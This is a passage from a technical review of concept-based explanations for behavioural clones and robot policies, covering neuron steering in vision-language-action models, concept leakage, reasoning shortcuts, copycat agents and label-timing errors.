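The standard deviations add less information than they seem to. If numbers between 0 and 1 have an average of p, their standard deviation can't exceed √(p(1 − p)), and it reaches this limit when every number is 0 or 1. For p = 0.42 the limit is 0.49, which is the standard deviation reported for orientation. Of the 24 scores that Sagar and colleagues tabulate for their three arm tasks, 17 have a standard deviation within 0.02 of the limit. They probably calculated the standard deviations from the individual zeros and ones. If so, each one combines uncertainty about the concept's direction with real differences between inputs, and is bound to be large whenever the score is near 0.5. It would be better to calculate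 a score for each direction v_r and report how much those scores vary.

Sagar and colleagues' most convincing example is an image classifier that a small wheeled robot used to avoid obstacles, not a behavioural clone. They trained it on pictures of an orange box and asked 20 engineering students what it had learned. Many guessed that it distinguished orange from other colours. BaTCAVe gave a high score to darkness instead, so the researchers varied the brightness of the box in the images, and the classifier's confidence changed. This test is better evidence than the score, because a measure based on concept activation vectors can give the maximum score to a property that has no effect on the output, as Goyal and colleagues found with coloured bars.

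### Steering a robot with "slow"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed concepts inside two vision-language-action models directly. They did not label any timesteps. They took the names from the models' own vocabulary, using the fact that part of each layer computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

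The weight fᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i for the input x. Each vector wᵢ has the same form as the vector from which the model computes its output tokens (pieces of words, or codes for actions), so one can convert wᵢ into a list of the tokens it makes more likely. If the top of the list contains several words about slowness, the neuron belongs in the "slow" group. To steer the robot, Häon and colleagues set the activity of every neuron in a group to a constant α.

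They first tested this on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, on ten long tasks from LIBERO. They used groups of 10 or 20 neurons and values of α between 2 and 20. The arm moved 28% further on average with the "fast" groups active than with the "slow" groups active. This comparison doesn't show whether the "fast" groups made the arm faster than normal or the "slow" groups made it slower.

Häon and colleagues also tested this on a real robot arm running a smaller model, π0-FAST. They fine-tuned the model on 120 demonstrations of moving a toy seal at different speeds, and separately on 75 demonstrations of moving a toy penguin at different heights. The instructions didn't mention speed or height. In ten runs per condition, activating the "slow" group of neurons produced the smallest movements, and activating the "low" group produced the lowest paths, but the "fast" and "high" groups gave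 results similar to no steering. Activating random neurons made little difference, and adding the descriptive word to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions while the computer recorded the actions the steered versions would have taken at each step. This makes the comparison fair because every version receives the same observations, but it doesn't show what happens when steered actions affect later observations. In the height test, the robot did carry out the steered actions.

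These results are good evidence that activating the "slow" neurons can slow the robot, but not that the neurons are responsible when it moves slowly without intervention. To test that, an experimenter would have to find runs without intervention in which the neurons are active as the robot slows down, then reduce their activity and see whether the robot speeds up. Setting the neurons to a large constant may also put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of neurons can combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron associated with "up" in one context may have a different effect in another.

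### Naming features and testing the names

Words from the vocabulary only loosely indicate what a neuron does in a robot. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use labelled timesteps instead. Their method, MIND, starts with features from a sparse autoencoder, as De Santis and colleagues did for image classifiers, then uses a fixed rule to match the features to a preset list of concepts.

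Some of the concepts are states, such as "bowl grasped", and others are decisions about the next action, such as "gripper closing next" or "arm going down next". In simulation, the simulator supplies the labels. On the real robot, a program computes them from the arm's movements, the hand's sensors and the camera images. A feature receives a concept's name if it meets two conditions:

- The concept holds at 90% or more of the points where the feature is active.
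- The feature is active at 5% or more of the points where the concept holds.

The name counts as confirmed only if the same is true in new episodes. On four LIBERO tasks with π0.5, 42 to 53 concepts per task passed this test. With the layer's original axes instead of the features, only 13 to 16 passed.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether the decision features control the arm. They held one feature at 1.5 times its highest value during autoencoder training and measured how often the robot moved in the direction the feature was named for. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movements. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, and the arm was 5 to 22 cm from its normal position within 20 steps. For these 12 movements, neither other features held at the same multiple nor random directions of equal strength raised the share by more than 8 percentage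 points.

In π0.5, the same test moved the arm the wrong way. Activating the feature named for movement in the positive x direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when random features were activated. The feature accurately predicted movement in the positive direction, so it was not mislabelled. For all nine named features tested, and for probes trained directly on the labels, the direction that best predicted a movement was opposed to the direction that would cause it.

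Suppose a network's output is y = 2u − 2a, and a is always half of u for natural inputs. Then y = 2a, so y rises with a, and a probe could predict y perfectly from a. But if an experimenter raises a by 1 without changing u, the output falls by 2. π0.5 may not work this way, but the example shows why the sign of a correlation can't establish the sign of an intervention's effect.

Naming decisions in π0.5 is also difficult because a feature can be named for an action that is already in its input. The part of the model that generates actions starts from random noise and refines it into an action over ten steps, with each step receiving the previous step's result. By the last step, the input includes a nearly finished action, and on the real robot 57–59% of the variation in the representation was a copy of the action. At the first step, when the input is noise, none of the features on the real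 robot received a name.

### The concepts that would count as reasons

Ahmed and colleagues have causal evidence only for decision features, such as "arm going down next", which they tested by holding them at fixed values. These features are the least useful as explanations because they restate the action. A state feature such as "gripper near bowl" could be a reason for closing the gripper, but their evidence for state features is only predictive.

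MIND nevertheless uses both to describe failures. If the gripper closes short of the bowl while "gripper closing next" is active and "gripper near bowl" is not, MIND attributes the failure to the policy's decision to close too early. A language model turns the record of active features into a short note. The language model's answers about the record are 85–89% correct for OpenVLA, but this measures whether the note agrees with the features, not whether the features caused the failure. The note identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases when checked against the simulator.

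Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in the list of concepts. The naming rule may also contribute, since a feature can be named after a concept even if it is inactive in up to 95% of the cases where the concept holds. When such a feature is inactive, the policy may still represent the concept another way, and MIND's note that it did not would be wrong. An active feature is much better evidence, because the concept holds in at least 90% of the cases where the feature is active.

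The features can still be useful for detecting failures, which only requires prediction. On π0.5 in simulation, an alarm based on the named features separated failed from successful runs about as well as one based on the whole layer, and it raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs, compared with 6% for the whole-layer alarm.

### When a decoded concept can be given as a reason

I think calling a decoded concept the reason for an action requires evidence from two interventions. Changing the concept in the input should change the action in the way the concept's name implies. Changing its internal representation, within the range that real inputs produce, should do the same. The concept must also be one that can be true while the robot takes a different action, because otherwise it only restates the action.

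The test for victims in the Minecraft grid would also work for "gripper near bowl". Just before the gripper closes, an experimenter would move the bowl away. In a second trial, the experimenter would leave the bowl in place and reduce the feature to the value it has when the bowl is far away. If the gripper stayed open both times, "it closed because it had detected the bowl within reach" would be a reasonable explanation. If it stayed open only when the bowl was moved, the policy would be responding to the bowl without using the feature. If the gripper closed both times, the policy might have learned when to close it from the timing of the demonstrations.

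The first intervention mostly failed in the instruction experiments, where naming a different object rarely changed what the robot picked up. A version of the second worked in the experiments with "slow" and with OpenVLA's decision features, though the values used may be unnatural and the concepts describe the movement itself. Nobody has reported either intervention on ConceptACT.

The two interventions also limit where the explanation applies. If π0.5 follows the instruction in scenes where the goal is open but ignores the named object in familiar scenes, then "because of the instruction" may explain its behaviour in one kitchen but not in another. An engineer whose only evidence is a probe can report that the policy's representation contained the concept, but should not claim that the policy acted because of it.

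## How concept explanations of cloned behaviour fail

A clone's explanation can be wrong even when the clone chooses the right action and scores every concept accurately. Some of the causes also affect image classifiers, where researchers have studied them most. Others arise because, in recorded behaviour, each action affects what the demonstrator sees next.

### How an accurate score can leak

Suppose a clone has a score for the concept "vehicle ahead". When a vehicle is ahead, the score is 0.6 if the driver turns left, 0.75 if she goes straight and 0.9 if she turns right. All three scores are above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the concept is correctly labelled present and the clone would give the same explanation, "vehicle ahead", for all three manoeuvres. But the score alone is enough for the action layer to determine the steering. If the manoeuvres are equally common, the score contains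 all log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information about the steering at these timesteps, while the present/absent label contains none.

Joint training encourages this leak. If the score were always 1, the action layer could do no better than give each manoeuvre a probability of 1/3, at a penalty of log 3 = 1.10 per timestep (natural logarithm). With the leak, the action penalty can fall almost to 0, while the average concept penalty rises from 0 to 0.30. The leak therefore lowers the total loss unless the weight λ on the concept penalty exceeds about 3.6. A higher weight may only make the leak harder to see, because scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 have an average penalty of just 0.02 and distinguish the manoeuvres equally well if the action layer is sensitive enough.

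Setting a leaking score by hand can change the clone's behaviour in unexpected ways. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes a common method, which is to replace the score with the 95th percentile of its usual values if the concept holds. In this example, that percentile would be 0.9 if right turns are frequent enough, so confirming that there is a vehicle ahead would make the clone turn right.

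Researchers described leakage soon after Koh and colleagues revived the bottleneck. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps to show that a network can score a concept accurately while relying on features that don't belong to it. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that continuous scores let the output layer use information about other concepts or about the answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) adds that leakage is similar in sequential training, where the concept predictor never learns from the answers. For example, the score for "vehicle ahead" might vary because a vehicle looks different from an angle during a turn, and the action layer can learn to use that variation. As a remedy, Havasi and colleagues (2022)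 proposed rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before the output layer receives them.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure the extra information that a score ĉᵢ contains about the answer y, compared with the correct label cᵢ:

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, I is mutual information, and H(y) is the entropy of the answer, or its uncertainty before anyone sees the score. For a clone, y is the demonstrator's action. In the driving example, the score contains 1.58 bits about the steering, the label contains 0, and H(y) is 1.58, so the CTL is 1, the maximum. A second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), is the same comparison for pairs of concepts, because a score can also contain information about another concept.

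Accuracy doesn't always reveal severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck networks on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both were 100% accurate on the concepts and on the answers. When every concept score was replaced with its correct value, the first network remained fully accurate. The second did 67 percentage points worse than an output layer trained on the correct values, because it had relied on information that those values don't contain. Across eight datasets, CTL correlated with this kind of accuracy gap, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84.

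Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, as the example with scores of 0.97 to 0.99 would suggest. When λ exceeded about 10, the networks sometimes learned the task poorly or leaked more. Leakage also increased in seven of nine comparisons when the output layer was too simple to represent the true rule, because the scores compensated for the missing complexity. This is a problem for clones because engineers often choose a linear action layer so that people can read it.

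A network that does well after its concepts are corrected may still leak extra information through them. Concept embedding models represent each concept by two vectors, one for when it holds and one for when it doesn't, and a correction selects the right vector. But the vectors can contain far more information than the concept itself. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90% of the concepts for bird photographs left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged.

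*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) trains these models to respond well to corrections by simulating corrections during training and giving extra weight to the errors that remain afterwards. This made later corrections much more effective. However, Parisini and colleagues examined concept embedding models trained with simulated corrections and found that, on two of five datasets, the vector for the correct state contained more information about the answer than the other vector. A correction can therefore improve the answer by selecting the more informative vector, even if the network makes little use of the concept itself.

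A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based network predicted the answer from the image instead of its concepts, so its concept scores had little to leak. A leakage measurement therefore needs a separate check that the concept scores affect the output.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of leakage in which a network's score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the network predict that a person is male. The paper proposes measuring leakage by how much better a simple classifier does when trained on the network's scores than when trained on the correct labels. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found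 that the stability of their own leakage measure depended on the choice of classifier. They tested it mostly on synthetic data.

### What it costs to stop leakage

Rounding removes the leak in the driving example because 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 all become 1. The clone can then no longer steer correctly unless the list contains other concepts that distinguish the manoeuvres.

Almudévar and colleagues measured this trade-off with a less drastic remedy. Their training loss penalises the squared distance between each score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept holds and −3 if it doesn't. They also add random noise to the scores so that the output layer can't use very small differences. In one experiment, the network had to identify the shape of an object, and the concepts were other properties of the picture that carry little information about shape. They deliberately left the object's horizontal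 position off the list of concepts. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about that position the scores removed beyond what the correct labels could. It also shows the accuracy on shapes and on bird species.

| Network | Uncertainty removed about the missing property | Accuracy on shapes | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 78.3% |
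| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 73.5% |

All four networks predicted the shape task's concepts with 100% accuracy, so about 75 percentage points of the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy on shapes came from information outside the listed concepts. Accuracy on the bird task fell much less because its concepts are far more informative about the answer. The ordinary bottleneck also kept some information about the object's vertical position, so networks can leak information even when it is irrelevant to the task.

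Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy shows the network relies less on unlisted information, so it isn't a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees, arguing that concept lists are nearly always incomplete and that a network without leakage is then too inaccurate to be worth explaining. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes keeping "benign" leakage, where the extra information is separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes. The leak in the driving example isn't benign, because setting the score to 1 destroys the information about steering.

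To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises wrong answers given after every concept has been set to its correct value. One bird classifier had scores for only 22 concepts, plus 500 unlabelled numbers. With the extra loss, it identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a network limited to the 22 concepts, and it responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five largest output-layer weights for each species were also among the limited network's five largest. Two limited networks trained from different starting points shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the classifier shared only 2.0 with the limited network.

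This is good evidence that the 22 concepts kept their usual role, but it doesn't show what the other 500 numbers do. The gain of about 26 percentage points must have come from information outside the list, so for many birds an explanation based on the 22 concepts leaves out what made the answer correct. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a network without leakage can't explain more. For a clone that drives a car, the extra accuracy may well be worth having. The display should then show how often the listed concepts alone would have produced the same action.

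### When the deciding concept is missing

Suppose a driver slows when, and only when, a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, but the concept list contains "crossing ahead" and nothing about pedestrians. In 1,000 recorded timesteps, someone is waiting at 100, and a crossing is ahead at 80 of those. A crossing is also ahead at 90 timesteps when nobody is waiting. A clone that uses only the crossing label would predict slowing with a probability of 80/170, or 47%, when a crossing is ahead and 20/830, or 2%, when one isn't. Its explanation for slowing would be the crossing, although the driver was responding only to pedestrians.

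Setting the score for "crossing ahead" to 0 would lower the probability of slowing from 47% to 2%, which would confirm this explanation. The explanation correctly describes why the clone slows, but not why the driver does. If the score also leaks information about whether someone is waiting, the explanation can be wrong about the clone too.

Missing concepts and leakage often occur together. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets and trained networks at three values of λ, leakage increased in 14 of the 15 cases. In one of their examples, a network recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the network may encode this in the score for the tumour's grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation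 for reasons unrelated to the grade.

They recommend checking the list of concepts before training the network. An engineer trains several output layers, from a linear one to very flexible ones, to predict the action from the correct concept labels. If none of them predicts it well, the list is incomplete. In the crossing example, the most accurate rule based on the label is never to slow, since the probability of slowing is below 50% whichever value the label takes. This rule is right at 900 of the 1,000 timesteps but wrong at all 100 where slowing is correct, so the engineer should check accuracy for each action as well as overall.

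The check takes little work once the labels exist, but it can't show which concepts are missing. Its result is also harder to interpret for human behaviour than for bird species. A bird's species is fixed, but a driver might slow down one day and not another in the same situation, so even a complete list of concepts wouldn't predict every action.

When nobody knows which concept to add, the network can learn extra ones without labels. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) tested this on BDD-OIA, a collection of driving scenes labelled with the right actions and the reasons for them. The extra concepts improved predictions over an ordinary bottleneck, but they are a side channel until someone finds out what they mean. An engineer can at least limit how many concepts contribute to each decision. De Santis and colleagues compare networks that use the same number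 of concepts per decision, because a network could otherwise gain accuracy by combining small amounts of leaked information from many scores.

### Right actions from the wrong concepts

A network can also use the wrong concept and still choose the right action. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut and have studied it mainly in neuro-symbolic AI, where a network learns to detect concepts, often without concept labels, and fixed logical rules derive the answer from them.

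*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives an example based on BDD-OIA, in which a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network could report a pedestrian whenever either is present, and never report a red light. It would still stop at exactly the right times, so the loss on its actions would be 0 and training would not correct the error. The network would then wrongly give a pedestrian as the reason for stopping at a red light on an empty street.

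In a dataset from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), a network is given pictures of handwritten digits and learns only from their sums, which are 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. A network that classifies 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 gets all three sums right and all four digits wrong. This shortcut fails if the network also has to predict the products, because 0 × 2 becomes 1 × 1. Having to predict more detailed actions might also help a driving clone learn the right concepts. If the driver stops at the line for a red light but further back for a pedestrian, a clone that has to predict where the car stops can't treat the two as one concept.

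Unlike leakage, a shortcut doesn't need continuous scores, so rounding them doesn't affect it. Setting scores by hand can also make the wrong explanation look right. At the red light, changing "pedestrian" from 1 to 0 would make the clone drive on, as if it had stopped for a pedestrian. But an ordinary check of concept accuracy reveals the problem. This check is possible on BDD-OIA because people have labelled the concepts in 16,000 training frames and about 6,500 others.

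Clones trained with a concept label for every timestep are fairly safe from shortcuts. The risk is greater when labels are scarce or have little weight in training, because the actions then largely determine what the concept scores mean. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that shortcuts also undermine explanations extracted from a network after training, so switching from a bottleneck to probes doesn't avoid them.

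A few labels can greatly improve concept accuracy. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) adds prototypes, reference points based on labelled examples, to three neuro-symbolic methods. With one labelled image of each digit, one method's concept accuracy rose from 13% to 95%. The paper also reports fewer shortcuts on BDD-OIA, but a single example is much less representative of pedestrians than of the digit 7.

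The problem is harder when the network has to learn the rule as well. If it swaps "red light" and "green light", a fixed rule produces wrong actions, but a learned action layer can swap their effects and still produce the right ones. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which training recovers both the concepts and the rule, and find that existing methods often fail to meet them, even when combined with several remedies. Most bottleneck clones have a learned action layer, so their engineers should rely on concept labels rather than actions to give the concepts their intended meanings.

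### Copying the demonstrator's past actions

Recorded behaviour contains traces of the demonstrator's own actions, and a clone can rely on these instead of the situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving clones. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the lamp is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

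Held-out recordings don't reveal the mistake, because the lamp predicts braking there too. De Haan and colleagues report results from an earlier study of clones in a realistic driving game. A clone that received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But when the clones drove, the one with the past positions covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

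The earlier clone that repeated the driver's previous action is an extreme case. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar one at a red light. The driver waits until the light turns green, then drives off. A clone that copies her last action is wrong only at the timestep when she starts to move, but when it controls the car, it never drives off.

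Wen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in six simulated robot tasks. They trained clones on pairs of successive observations, from which a network can often infer the previous action, and measured how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's in all six tasks. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forwards, the squared prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the demonstrator. Clones with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward. This test is useful for explanations because it needs no concept labels.

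Concept labels don't necessarily prevent copying, because the concept scores can pick up the same traces. The driver often brakes for pedestrians, so the dashboard lamp is often on when there is a pedestrian ahead. A network that learns to score "pedestrian ahead" may use the lamp as evidence. The score would be accurate on most recordings, but it would partly depend on whether the driver was already braking. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a similar mistake by a robot that learns to make coffee. If the cup is always next to a bowl in the demonstrations, the robot may infer the cup's position from the bowl. A concept score for the cup's position could then be correct in every demonstration but wrong if someone moved the bowl.

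Some concept lists make copying easy by including the demonstrator's own movement. At the red light, a bottleneck clone with a score for "stopped" can stay still because it is already stopped. Its explanation would be perfectly faithful and could show an engineer why the car never drives off, but it would not explain why the driver waited. CW-Net's concepts also include "stopped", so this choice isn't unusual.

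### Remedies for copying

Wen and colleagues remove some of the information about the previous action from the clone's internal representation. They train a second network to predict the previous action from this representation and the current action, and train the clone to make that prediction as difficult as possible. This removes only the information about the previous action that the current one doesn't share. Removing all of it would also remove much of what the clone needs, because the two actions are usually the same. The selective method improved performance across a variety of tasks and needs no new recordings, but someone must first recognise that the previous action is the problem.

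de Haan and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows which inputs are misleading. They train a single policy that works with any subset of the inputs:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of inputs, G is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies them item by item, so a zero in G hides the matching input. Training uses random choices of G. The researchers then find the best G by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where policies with different G disagree, or by letting those policies act and comparing their rewards.

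This method needs separate inputs with distinct meanings, which are hard to obtain from images. A concept list could provide them. Ten concepts have 1,024 possible subsets. If the best subset left out "stopped", that would be evidence that the demonstrator wasn't using that concept. de Haan and colleagues didn't test the method with concepts, and it would fail if the other concepts' scores also contained the information in "stopped". The search also requires either a demonstrator who can answer questions or test runs in which poor versions of the policy can fail safely.

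Other remedies use different kinds of extra data. *GABRIL* (2025) discourages the clone from relying on irrelevant parts of the image by using recordings of where the demonstrator looked. These recordings also help with explanations because they show whether the driver looked at a pedestrian who was in view, but they require an eye tracker during the demonstrations. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state and uses the results to decide which observations to hide. It doesn't require asking the demonstrator questions, but its experiments cover only two simple control tasks.

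### Why random splits overstate accuracy

Neighbouring timesteps are nearly identical, so testing on randomly chosen timesteps can overstate how accurate the concept scores are. Suppose an engineer tests on a random 20% of timesteps and trains on the rest. Each test timestep then has a 1 − 0.2² = 96% chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set. A network that had only memorised the recordings could score almost every test timestep correctly by matching it to its neighbour.

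The remedy is to hold out whole trajectories, as Oguntola and colleagues did with their Minecraft missions. If the clone has to work for new drivers or on new roads, the test set should contain drivers or roads that are absent from training. This leaves much less independent evidence than the number of timesteps suggests. A standard approximation for the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

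where n is the total number of test timesteps, m is the number per trajectory, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors at two timesteps of the same trajectory. Fifteen missions of 1,200 timesteps give n = 18,000. If ρ is only 0.1, this is worth about 150 independent timesteps.

High accuracy can also mean very little for a concept that rarely changes. A rule that repeats the previous label, as the clone repeated the driver's previous action, is nearly always right, so accuracy around the changes is worth reporting separately.

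### States the demonstrator never reached

Compounding errors take a clone into situations that nobody recorded, where its concept scores are as untested as its actions. Suppose the clone has a 1% chance at each timestep of leaving the kinds of situation covered by the recordings, and never returns. After 100 timesteps, it has a 63% chance of having left and has spent an average of 37 timesteps in unfamiliar situations. If its concept scores are 95% accurate in familiar situations and 60% accurate elsewhere, their overall accuracy falls to 82%. The errors are concentrated in the part of the run where the clone is doing badly and someone is most likely to consult the explanation.

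Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. Skilled demonstrators rarely miss, so in their recordings the gripper is nearly always holding the cup when it closes. A network trained on these recordings can learn to score "cup grasped" only by whether the gripper is closed. After a miss, the score would still be high, the robot would lift its empty gripper, and the explanation would be that it had grasped the cup. The explanation would correctly identify the score that led to the movement, but a person might take it as confirmation that the robot had the cup.

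de Haan and colleagues describe the same change in the relationship between inputs and actions, although they didn't study concept scores. The dashboard lamp predicts the human driver's braking because she responds to the road. Once the clone is driving, the lamp reflects only the clone's own braking, and any concept score that relies on it changes its meaning too.

To find these errors, engineers have to let the clone act, then label the concepts in the situations it reaches. In a simulator, a program can do this with little human effort. On a real road, it requires supervised test drives and people to label them, and engineers have to repeat the work whenever a new version of the clone behaves differently. Ye and colleagues' method of choosing states on which several concept networks disagree could reduce the number of labels needed.

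Clones that only forecast what a person will do are much less exposed to this problem, but they can still have it if their forecasts influence the person. For example, if an assistant tells Minecraft players what the beeps mean, those players will act differently from the ones in its training data.

### Labels that miss the moment of decision

A driver needs time to notice a stationary vehicle, decide to brake and move her foot, but the log records only the foot movement. Someone who labels the video may not notice the approach until the car slows down, so the label "approaching a stopped vehicle" can start after the braking it is supposed to explain. If an approach lasts 20 timesteps and the label starts two timesteps late, the label is correct for 90% of the approach but missing when the driver starts to brake. A network trained on such labels may learn to detect the slowing instead of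 the vehicle.

The opposite error occurs when a program labels the vehicle as soon as a sensor can detect it, long before the driver reacts. The concept is then present at many timesteps where she keeps her speed, so the clone learns only a weak link between the concept and braking.

An engineer can look for both errors by shifting the labels earlier and later and checking which shift best predicts changes in the driver's actions. If the labels predict these changes best when moved a second earlier, they probably start late. This doesn't establish exactly when they should start, because the driver's reaction time varies and she may have responded to something else. Showing labellers only the recording up to the current timestep, without the speed or the pedals, also helps, but it slows their work. Where gaze recordings exist, the driver's first look at the vehicle gives the earliest plausible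 time for her decision.

### What bottlenecks and interventions reveal

A strict bottleneck prevents some of these failures but makes others harder to notice. The table compares the bottleneck with two kinds of intervention: setting a score by hand, and changing the scene while keeping the previous action fixed.

| Failure | Effect of a strict bottleneck | Setting a score by hand | Changing the scene |
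|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Hides it behind a correct name | Often exposes it, but a good result doesn't rule it out | Exposes it if the score changes while the concept doesn't |
| Missing concept | Credits a listed concept instead | Confirms that the clone uses the listed concept | Shows what the clone responds to, but not what the driver responded to |
| Reasoning shortcut | Hides it behind correct actions | Seems to confirm the wrong concept | Exposes it |
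| Copied action | Prevents it if no score contains the previous action | May expose it if a score describes movement | Exposes it if the clone ignores the change |

Neither intervention can correct for a bad test split, late labels or untested situations if it uses only the original recordings. To address these problems, the engineer needs new trajectories and the clone's own runs, and also needs to check the timesteps where the action changes.

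The failures are easiest to control when the bottleneck is strict and the concept scores are rounded, stay accurate on new trajectories, and don't describe the demonstrator's own movement. If the rounded scores match their labels, they can't leak extra information, and the network can't have confused two concepts. The main remaining problem is then a missing concept, which usually shows up as wrong actions instead of being hidden in the scores. Few engineers would accept those actions in a clone that has to drive, but they are often acceptable in one that only forecasts or assesses behaviour.
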